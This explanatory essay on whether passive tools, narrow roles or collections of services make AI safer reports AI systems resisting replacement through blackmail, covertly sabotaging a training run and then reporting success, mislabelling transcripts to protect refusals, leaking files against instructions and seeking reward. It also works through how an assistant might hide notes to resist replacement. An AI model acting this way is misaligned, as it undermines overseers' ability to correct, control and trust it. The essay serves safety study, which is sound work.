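Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data learns faster than one that can't. Suppose a system has to find a cut-off point on a scale to within a thousandth of the scale's length. It needs about 1,000 random examples. If it can choose its examples, ten are enough, because testing the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time, and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. For any error rate ε, choosing examples reduces the number needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Google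 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, which brought it to professional level. It surpassed human players after it began to play against itself and could explore positions that no human game contained.

This is good evidence that choosing actions helps a system learn, but many of the choices Gwern describes affect only what happens inside the computer. A network chooses which part of an input to focus on, how long to keep computing or which training example to use next. AlphaGo's practice games also affected nothing outside the machine. A system could make all these choices and still only display its answer to people. Gwern would object that even a displayed answer can affect the world, because people act on it. Millions of drivers follow Google Maps, for example, which changes the traffic it predicts.

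Karnofsky had answered some of this in advance. A tool could work from fixed data and tell its users when it needed more, and the users could drop steps of human review once those steps had proved unnecessary. He also considered the claim that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution, so they would ignore the institute's theories about safe agents too. He thought security measures to stop them would be a better response.

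In 2016 he still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls guessing that AI experts were unconcerned because they had a strong counterargument, probably the tool-agent distinction. As he got to know the field, he found that most of them hadn't considered the question. He also gives a technical reason in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, may make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Together with deep learning, it also makes it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers.

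### How the predictions fared

Language models first reached the public as tools. They took in and displayed text, so they could explain tax law or debug a program but could not file a return or run the code. A contributor to the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) credits Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing this, but thinks Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because people were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

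AI models needed only modest additions to become agents. Software around the model passes its output to other programs as commands, returns the results to the model as new input, and repeats this until the task is done. As of late 2026, such agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the clinic, letting the assistant's account write to the calendar might be enough to turn the assistant from a tool into an agent.

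Karnofsky was therefore right that developers can separate calculation from action, since the same model can work in a chat window or run a computer. But any later programmer can add the action that the first one left out. He was also right that a system can have broad ability without being built to act. He expected tools to remain the default, but they did so only until agents worked well enough to sell.

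The premise about inspection has held up less well, because a language model doesn't produce a list of options with a score for each, and nobody can read its reasons from its weights. But getting a tool to understand what its user wants turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky suggested. He doubted that a tool would do this, and called the component "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how it would work. Another contributor to the 2023 discussion recalls an old thought experiment in which a machine told to fill a cauldron goes to absurd lengths to make sure it is full. The contributor observes that ChatGPT usually interprets such requests sensibly, but adds that this is no reason for complacency about deception or the pursuit of power.

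None of this confirms Armstrong's argument about plans. People turned the models into agents because they wanted agents, and no tool had to recommend it. The spread of agents also doesn't show how dangerous they are compared with tools. Gwern's economic argument explains why people give up a safeguard, but the safeguard could still be very valuable.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Karnofsky assumed that a program which only displays its answers has no reason to mislead anyone. This holds for a hand-coded route planner, but a language model gets its behaviour from training. It first learns to imitate human writing, and then developers reward it for answers that people approve of. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helps to lead, warns in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that this training can produce anything from harmless-seeming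 flattery to deception. If LawZero is right, a developer can't make a model a tool in Karnofsky's sense just by removing its power to act, because the model's answers may already serve a goal.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. Both parts express uncertainty as probabilities. The system could help researchers, check the actions an agent proposes, or support work on safer superintelligent AI.

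*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method, which begins by rewriting the training text so that claims don't count as facts. If a clinic's website says that a scan is painless, the data records "the clinic's website said that the scan is painless". The system then has to estimate the probability that the scan really is painless. This is meant to teach the system to explain why people write what they write, instead of to write like them.

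The central component, called the Predictor, takes a statement *y* and some context *x*, and estimates how likely the statement is to be true:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*<sub>*n*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

Here *Q* is the Predictor's answer, and *P*<sub>*n*</sub> is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by combining initial assumptions with the *n* items of data. A second component can generate intermediate statements, like the steps in a mathematician's proof sketch, for the Predictor to evaluate.

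Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. If a clinic trains a model on patients' satisfaction, the model may learn to promise short waits because patients like to hear that. A Predictor trained on a fixed set of past records is not rewarded for pleasing answers. Developers may add later outcomes to the data for a future training run, but they may not use those outcomes to pick the version whose answers had the effects they liked.

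Separate code decides whether to release an answer. Let *p* be the predicted probability of harm if the system gives the answer, and *p*₀ the probability if it gives none. The code withholds the answer if

log [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] − log [ *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀) ] > α

where α is a threshold that people set. If the answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the left side is about 0.7 in natural logarithms, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

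Bengio, Richardson and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm even behind this check:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is defined by grouping all possible Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

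They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, such as repeated assurances that each step of a dangerous plan is safe, and random errors would rarely fit together like that. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer. Both estimates rest on reasoning rather than measurement, and the bound is only as reliable as they are. *C* could be large if training favoured some feature that happened to correlate with danger.

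The paper is theoretical and gives only requirements, not a finished method, for the step that separates claims from facts. Its guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also measures safety by what can be predicted from the data, so a hazard missing from the data could still get through. LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

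Even so, the proposal improves on the 2012 version. It gives a training-based reason why a learned system might have no goals of its own, and it offers an automatic check that could work much faster than a person. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch while the Predictor estimates the consequences. That would answer part of Gwern's economic objection, because a human would not have to approve every step.

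But the combined system is an agent with a passive component inside it. LawZero says it is now researching such extensions. The training rules also exclude reinforcement learning that rewards effects in the world, which may make the model less capable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that predictions alone can guide the design of scientific experiments. It is unknown whether that approach would keep pace with agents that learn by experimenting.

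### Passive systems and narrow ones

In 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, treated passivity as one of several options for making AI safer. He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and recommends building systems that lack at least one of them. A very intelligent system could then be general if it only answered questions, or autonomous if it worked in only one field. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also list separate ways to reduce risk from agents: limiting a system's knowledge to one field, restricting its actions, keeping it from planning far ahead, or having another system check what it does.

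A tool is therefore different from a narrow system, and a product can be either one without the other.

| | Only answers | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | Route planner | Booking assistant, trading program |
| **Many tasks** | Chatbot without access to other software | Agent with a browser, e-mail and a programming environment |

A general chatbot that can't act still gives its user all of its knowledge. If someone wants help with malicious code, it makes little difference that the chatbot can't run the code, because the user can. Passivity mainly protects against harm that the system would do without a person deciding on it, including harm from prompt injection and instrumental goals.

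A narrow agent, by contrast, may be useless for writing malicious code and still do damage within its task before anyone can intervene. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated trading software, which nobody would call intelligent, ran up losses while staff tried to work out what had gone wrong. The security agents that broke their clients' rules in Caldwell and colleagues' tests also had narrow assignments.

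The argument that tools are safer than agents supports narrow deployment only when narrowing removes actions the model could otherwise take. Claude Security meets this condition because its general model can only suggest patches for a person to approve. The argument doesn't apply to a booking assistant that can change the calendar by itself, even if it refuses to discuss anything else.

The clinic can decide for each kind of action whether the assistant acts on its own or only makes a proposal. The assistant could book and move routine appointments itself, since those mistakes are easy to reverse, but only propose cancelling a chemotherapy session. A receptionist can check a few such proposals a day properly, but if she has to confirm every booking, she may soon approve them without reading them.

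## Does a narrow role make a model less likely to act for ends of its own?

A receptionist who confirms each cancellation can stop a bad one, but she can't tell what the assistant is aiming at. A narrow role might also make the assistant less likely to pursue ends of its own, since a system that only books appointments seems to have little reason to gather resources, resist replacement or deceive its operator. This argument combines three claims: that the role removes a model's means of pursuing its own ends, that it removes the reasons to pursue them, and that narrow training keeps such ends from forming. The claim about means has the best support. The claim about training may well be true, but it is of little use to a clinic that rents a model somebody else has already trained on broad data.

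### How a small goal can have large consequences

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of many designs would tend to share certain instrumental goals: protecting themselves, acquiring resources and guarding their goals against change. His opening example was a robot with a very narrow role, playing chess. If the robot aims to win as many games as possible, being switched off would stop it from winning more, and having more computers would help it play better. Omohundro expected that, without special precautions, it would resist shutdown and try to break into other machines.

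The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would raise the chance of success for many final goals in many situations. The final goal can be trivial. For example, a system that only calculates digits of pi can always use another computer, because the digits never end.

The argument applies only to systems with goals that extend beyond the task at hand. Such a system must also have enough information about its situation to recognise that someone could switch it off or get in its way, and some means of preventing that.

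Suppose the clinic's assistant aims only to find this patient a suitable slot. Once she has her confirmation, shutting the assistant down doesn't interfere with that goal. Now suppose it aims to keep the calendar as full as possible over the year. A shutdown in June would prevent it from making six months of bookings, and a receptionist who blocks out an afternoon for staff training would also get in its way. Both goals concern only appointments, so limiting a goal's subject gives little protection against the behavior Omohundro predicts, and limiting how far ahead the goal reaches gives a good deal more.

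### Taking away the means

Suppose that the assistant has somehow come to value staying in service, and that the software firm plans to replace it. It could hide notes in calendar entries that would help later copies of itself interfere with the replacement. Say that success is worth 10 to the assistant, that failure costs it 5 because the staff would find the notes and switch it off sooner, and that the plan works with probability *p*. The expected value of trying is

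10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

With *p* = 0.5, this comes to 2.5, so the assistant tries. If the firm then limits calendar entries to a name and a time, *p* might fall to 0.2. The value would then be −2, so the assistant would not try and would keep booking appointments. The restriction would change the assistant's choice but not how much it values staying in service.

Good behaviour of this kind depends on the restriction and on the stakes. If success were worth 50, trying would have a positive expected value even at *p* = 0.2, since 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 6. A more capable model might also find a method that the firm hadn't considered, which would raise *p* again. A clean record is very weak evidence that an assistant has no such preference, because one that has the preference but doesn't act on it because its odds are poor would produce the same calendar.

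Still, a great advantage of limiting the means is that the firm doesn't need to know what the model values. But it must know what the model can reach, and it can easily get that wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents, which the company reported in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them access to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the testers had deliberately given it access. Whatever the models were aiming at, in the three incidents Anthropic reported they had means that the people running the tests didn't know about.

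### An ordinary job with a threat in it

The claim about a model's reasons to misbehave is harder to test, since it requires a model that could misbehave but whose role gives it no reason to. The best-known experiments instead give the model a reason. *When AI Agents Turn Rogue* (Wolf, 2025) describes how Anthropic put 16 leading models into simulated companies, where they could read e-mail and send messages without anyone's approval. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 monitored a fictional company's e-mails and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness.

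The blackmail for which the study became known had already appeared in Anthropic's tests of Claude 4. According to the description quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, the model saw e-mails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 would often threaten to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The larger study found the problem in other companies' models too. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to reach their goals or to keep themselves running.

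Reading a company's e-mail is an ordinary office job, and giving the model that job didn't prevent any of this. But the scenario met all the conditions of Omohundro's argument. The model's assigned goal went far beyond handling the day's mail, and one inbox contained the news of its replacement, the secret and the channel for using it. The clinic's assistant can't read staff e-mail, so it would have neither the news nor the secret. Few real inboxes contain both a threat to the model and a ready means of countering it, which is a good reason not to treat such results as a forecast of how often deployed models will blackmail people.

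Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They used an AI auditor to run simulated deployments and look for new failures in newer models from six developers. In the clearest case of a model working against its operator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as the main research agent on a fictional alignment project.

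The project team planned a training run that would remove some of a model's ability to report on its own states. The project's records showed that Gemini had twice objected on welfare grounds, and that the project lead had responded by restricting its posting in the discussion channel and telling it that the decision was final. In the transcript, Gemini reasons that cancelling the run openly would fail because the team would restart it. It replaces a file so that the run has none of the intended effect, then reports that everything went well. It admits the substitution only when the lead asks direct questions.

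This calculation resembles the one about the calendar notes, except that the lead had removed the open means of resistance. Cancelling the run also looked hopeless, so the best remaining option was to resist covertly. When an operator restricts a model's ability to object, the model may therefore object in less visible ways.

Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, and the other ten models never intervened covertly in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the run and told the team in 13 of 20 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 7, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2. The samples are small, so 11 cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, and none in 20 with a rate of up to 16%.

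The bigger uncertainty is what the rates represent. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures on purpose and refined this scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against reading the results as a ranking. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the run in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior. Gemini's role was also broad. The system prompt described two months of work on the project and called Gemini the team's technical lead in all but title.

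A model's own goals are not necessarily selfish. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was hiding a payment to himself from his investors. In some runs it helped him hide the payment. In another, it passed details from his files to the lawyer handling the startup's closure, and later warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid this too, since a model may not take on extra goals, including enforcing the law. That rule restricts the scope of a model's goals, and the intended response was to refuse to help.

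### A role with only two answers

One experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes much closer to a narrow role by having the model act as a judge. AI developers use judges to read a transcript and return a label, which may determine whether the transcript enters a training set. The judge in the experiment has no tools, inbox or history, and can give only one of two answers.

The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The instructions concerned either experiments meant to cause distress in AI models or the surveillance of citizens. Each judge had to decide whether the model had complied with the instruction, and the right answer was always no. Lynch and colleagues then varied one sentence, about what would happen to the label:

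- In the standard version, transcripts with the label "non-compliant" would train future models not to refuse like this.
- In the reversed version, transcripts with the label "compliant" would serve as the bad examples, so a false label would count against the refusal.
- In the remaining version, the sentence was missing.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of standard cases, 16.7% of reversed cases and 27.8% of cases without the sentence. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same, so the difference must have come from the stated use of the label. In some cases, the judge writes in its reasoning that the model refused, then gives the false label to protect the refusal from training.

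A choice between two labels carries one bit of information, less than the clinic's choice among eight departments. The format limited how much the judge could do in one answer, but it did not stop the judge from using that answer for a purpose outside its task, and thousands of such answers could shape the next model. The clinic's firm would run the same risk if it used a model to grade its assistant's conversations, such as one in which the assistant refused to tell patients a convenient lie.

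Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the standard version, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. These lower rates offer little reassurance about those models, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts on subjects where Claude models often take a moral stand, and didn't search as hard for subjects that might have the same effect on the others.

Two changes to the role helped a great deal. When the instructions specified that any refusal counts as non-compliance, whatever its motive, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels in the standard version fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. It often declined to give a label instead, which Anthropic's rules for Claude permit. The other change kept the looser question but added a third label for declining. Most Claude judges then used that label in most cases, though Sonnet 4.6 still returned a wrong label 26.7% of the time.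 Defining the task precisely and giving the model a permitted way to decline therefore did more to prevent wrong labels than the narrowness of the role did. It also seems wise not to tell the model what the grades are for, at least when it doesn't need to know.

A narrow role might still remove some of the reasons a model would act for ends of its own. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that a model could develop an ambitious long-term goal because somebody gives it an especially ambitious task. This might need to happen only once, since one copy of the model could pass the goal to others through shared memory or context. If that is right, booking appointments is a safer job than running a company, and an assistant that starts every conversation afresh is safer than one that keeps notes. This is a conjecture about how such goals arise and spread, but it is easy to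 act on.

### Two routes to general ability

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two ways AI could come to do most of what people do. In the task-based approach, developers train systems for each task, much as engineers had to design a separate device for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns broadly and then takes on new tasks with little or no special training, as people do. Ngo expected the second approach to matter most for jobs like running a company, because nobody can give a system millions of practice runs at a job that takes years.

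Narrow training plausibly prevents far-reaching goals when a model is trained only on its task. A network trained only on calendars has probably learned nothing about servers, replacement or the people who decide on them, so it doesn't meet the condition of having information about its own situation. Today's general-purpose models, however, are trained on broad data before anyone restricts them to a task. The clinic's model acquired most of its tendencies before the clinic's firm wrote a system prompt, and later fine-tuning on a narrow task can add bad ones, as emergent misalignment shows.

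Training on a single task doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended goal either. In a well-known experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, but it learned to run to the right instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such mistakes across more than 100 training sequences, each with one or more tasks, and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents behave outside training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games that each contain a different loophole. Language models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

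Most of these goals, though wrong, are limited in scope. An agent whose goal is to run to the right has no reason to acquire more computers or resist shutdown. Narrow training seems to limit what a model's goal can be about, but whether it is the goal the developer wanted depends on the quality of the reward.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning on almost any task could give a model the goal of getting a good grade. During training, a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows their intentions behaves the same as one that works out what the grader rewards and does that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second behavior reward-seeking and presents a way to measure it.

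Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers should keep the promise more often when the leadership prefers honesty, while a reward-seeker should keep it more often when the grader rewards honesty.

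Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run for capability, with no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise in 40% of cases if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, the results changed much less over the run.

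Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation. A model might follow habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat, yet reason about graders when it works as an agent on tasks that resemble its training exercises. Two equally narrow products built on the same model could therefore differ in how often the model acts for the sake of an imagined grade. It might never do so in conversations about appointments, which look nothing like a programming exercise with an automatic grader, but might do so more often as a code scanner, because that work closely resembles such an exercise.

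A pure reward-seeker could still be dangerous in a clinic, where nobody hands out rewards. Højmark and colleagues argue that its behaviour would then have nothing to guide it, since it never aimed at what its developers wanted. Other models might seek good grades as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and these would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously, including a desire to be deployed. An assistant with that motive would behave impeccably while the clinic was deciding whether to keep it.

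### Why variety in training might matter

A simple equation helps to explain which habits spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows it from population genetics. Let *q* be the share of a model's answers that show some behaviour, and let *L* = log [*q* / (1 − *q*)]. If the behaviour earns rewards that lie *g* standard deviations above the alternatives, then each batch of training changes *L* by roughly

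Δ*L* = *c* × *g*

where *c* is a constant of the training recipe. With *c* estimated from a single run, predictions from this kind of equation had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains in reward in 318 training runs. The equation also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 batches and *c* × *g* is 0.01. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 1,000 starts at *L* = −6.9. If all the batches come from one task, any trick that works on that task reaches *L* = 3.1, or 96% of answers. If the batches are split evenly among ten tasks, a trick that works on only one of them is reinforced in 100 batches and ends up in about 0.3% of answers. But a habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful on all ten tasks, so it is reinforced in all 1,000 batches and still reaches 96%.

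In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations develop a fuller mathematical framework of this sort. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The example with ten tasks assumes that what the model learns on one task carries over completely to the others. In practice, learning carries over only in part, and the prediction depends on reward-seeking carrying over better than ordinary skills do.

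This is the best theoretical reason to think that narrow training is safer. But the same pressure favours every general habit that raises reward, so training a model on one task to avoid reward-seeking also leaves it somewhat worse at careful reading and arithmetic. Narrow training doesn't reward honesty either. In the single-task example, the trick that reached 96% could have been a way of cheating.

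### Credit for one step at a time

Training can also be narrow in time. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method in 2025 called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action at step *t* credit for everything that follows:

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. MONA replaces all the later terms with an overseer's opinion of the step itself:

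*r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *A*<sub>*t*</sub>

The overseer can take the future into account when setting the approval *A*<sub>*t*</sub>, by favoring a step that looks useful for later. But the model gets no credit for what actually happens later, so training can't teach it a multi-step plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

Suppose the clinic's assistant first turns a patient's message into a list of conditions and then looks for a slot that meets them. An automatic check rewards any slot that meets every condition on the assistant's list. The patient wants a morning appointment after her blood test, but not while her sister is visiting. With the full list, the assistant finds a slot 60% of the time. If it leaves out the sister's visit, it always finds one. In ordinary training, the full list earns an average reward of 0.6 and the shorter one earns 1, so the assistant learns to leave out conditions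 that are hard to meet. Under MONA, an overseer who reads the list might give the full version 0.9 and the shorter one 0.3, so the assistant learns to write down what the patient asked for.

One of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues had much the same structure. A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write easier tests. In another experiment, a model that reviewed loan applications in two steps learned to pass forbidden information about applicants from the first step to the second in a form that the overseer didn't notice. In a simple simulation, an agent meant to push one box into a hole learned to block a camera so that it could push in more boxes. Training with MONA prevented all three behaviors.

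MONA can make a model less capable, since the model can't learn a good long-term strategy unless the overseer recognises each step as good. It also doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step. But it addresses the right part of Omohundro's argument, because a model whose training never rewarded later outcomes is less likely to pursue them. The clinic's firm could use MONA when fine-tuning the assistant, but this wouldn't undo the developer's years of earlier training by other methods.

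### Does skill at long tasks bring wants with it?

If long-term goals come with the ability to do long tasks, it may be impossible to keep a capable model free of them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argued something close to this in 2023, when he wrote that skill at long tasks and "wanting" go together. By "wanting" he meant only a pattern of behaviour. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it finds another way to its goal whatever its opponent does. Long tasks are full of surprises, so a system that finishes them must also keep steering toward its target when its first plan fails.

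The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this kind of wanting may be quite harmless. If a model pursues whatever its prompt asks for, and adapts when it meets an obstacle, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The argument for danger depends on models having wants that people can neither control nor test. Others objected that Soares's claim was too vague to bet on, because he hadn't specified what a model would have to do to count as not wanting anything.

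Agents have since become good at long tasks, and the evidence partly supports both sides. The security agents that Caldwell and colleagues tested often broke their clients' rules when the rules blocked the only way to finish. This is the persistence Soares described, but the agents were pursuing the job the client had assigned, as Christiano's reply would suggest. Gemini's sabotage of the training run is harder to reconcile with Christiano's reply, because it went against Gemini's instructions. But the scenario also supplied the history of objections that Gemini acted on, so the prompt arguably set this aim too. The judges are the hardest case for Christiano, because nobody had asked them to protect other models' refusals.

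A model may also fail at a long task without pursuing any goal. Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether failing systems will pursue unintended goals or just take nonsensical actions that serve no goal. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub considers most present models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about later ones.

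If Soares is right, the length of a job matters more than its subject. An assistant that books a patient's appointment needs only a minute or two, and if it fails, it can hand the patient to the front desk. An agent that spends a night repairing one large program also has a single task, but it runs into hundreds of obstacles, and some of them will be restrictions its operator set on purpose.

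## Can narrow systems add up to a general one?

A developer could split the repair of a program into hundreds of short jobs instead of having one agent work on it all night. One model would find a fault, another would write the fix and a third would test it. Together they would repair the program, though none would need a goal that lasted more than a few minutes. With enough such narrow models, a system could do almost anything.

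### General ability as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a task with limited resources, delivers a result and stops. In his main example, a translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, but it only turns one text into another and then stops. The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. If a customer needs something that no existing service can do, the development service builds a new service that can do it.

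Drexler expects this partly because engineers already build AI this way. A self-driving car that takes spoken directions combines separate components for vision, planning and speech. AI research also consists of separate tasks, such as designing chips and developing benchmarks, that people can automate one by one. Progress could therefore become very fast without a system that rewrites itself. A single agent that could do everything would arrive late, when services already did most of what people wanted from it.

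Drexler also thinks services would be safer than such an agent. A service that finishes within minutes gains nothing from avoiding shutdown or hoarding computers, just like an assistant that only aims to find one patient an appointment. Developers can test a service thoroughly before release because it doesn't keep changing itself. They can also have one service propose a plan and another look for flaws in it. Drexler rejects the assumption that a group of intelligent systems must behave like one big agent. A client who distrusts one service can consult its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent.

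Another of his arguments concerns unused abilities. A simple way to write it, though not his own, is to suppose that developers pick the system with the highest value of

*Q* − λ*C*

where *Q* is the quality of its work on the task, *C* is the computing it uses, and λ is the weight they give to that cost. An ability that the task doesn't need adds nothing to *Q*. If it adds *c* to *C*, it lowers the score by λ*c*, so strong optimisation removes it. Drexler compares this to a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers.

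The argument doesn't fit most narrow deployments today, because nobody optimises a frontier model for booking appointments. The developer spreads the cost of the model's surplus abilities over thousands of products, and the clinic's firm would need its own model to get rid of those abilities. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler acknowledges that he had no idea how strong and general language models would become.

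Drexler now expects large general models to specialise in coordinating smaller ones, mainly because of cost. Training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size, since a larger model has more parameters and also needs more text. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could train (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion each. Together they would have ten times as many parameters as the large model, and each would be cheaper to run. The real gain is smaller, because every specialist has to learn ordinary language again. Developers can avoid this repetition by making all the specialists from one general model, but then the specialists start with abilities their tasks don't require. Drexler also grants that specialising and coordinating models have been expensive in other ways, though he expects AI to lower both costs.

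### The case for a single agent

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo mainly objects to Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) on the grounds that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubts that many difficult tasks can be split into parts that people can specify. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays would share that work. Scheduling the patient who wants "any morning after my blood test, but not while my sister is visiting" is a smaller example of the problem, because a service that could process language but not calendars couldn't work out what to ask her. Ngo also points out that people use the same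 mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once.

Language models have confirmed much of this, since a single model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. But companies sell that model in many bounded roles, much as Drexler expected, so his account fits today's products better than it fits the models inside them. This difference matters for safety because Drexler expected that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, but a translation service built on a general model probably could.

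### Goals that no part has

Even a system made only of services might behave like an agent. Ngo imagines a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI suggests or on the way another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. Its narrow systems merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with the open-ended goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

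Something also has to choose which services to use and in what order. Ngo argues that a service trained to do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans for a very long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would build this coordinating service out of bounded services too, so the dispute again depends on how well such tasks can be divided.

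*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raised the possibility that a system of specialised tools could act as an agent. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. In 2025 he added that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself. Testing that model alone might reveal little cause for concern.

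Drexler would give the parts opposing roles to stop them from working together against their users. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a system in which competing models propose plans, other models criticise the plans, people choose among them, and specialised systems each carry out a limited piece. He argues that such a system can be trustworthy even if none of its parts is. This depends on the critics making different mistakes, because critics that are copies of one model may all miss the same bad plan.

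The critics may also share a preference with the model they are checking. Claude judges mislabelled transcripts to protect another Claude model's refusals, even though they had the narrow role of critic and could not communicate with that model. Drexler recommends using diverse models, but a clinic that buys assistants from three firms may find that they all run on the same model.

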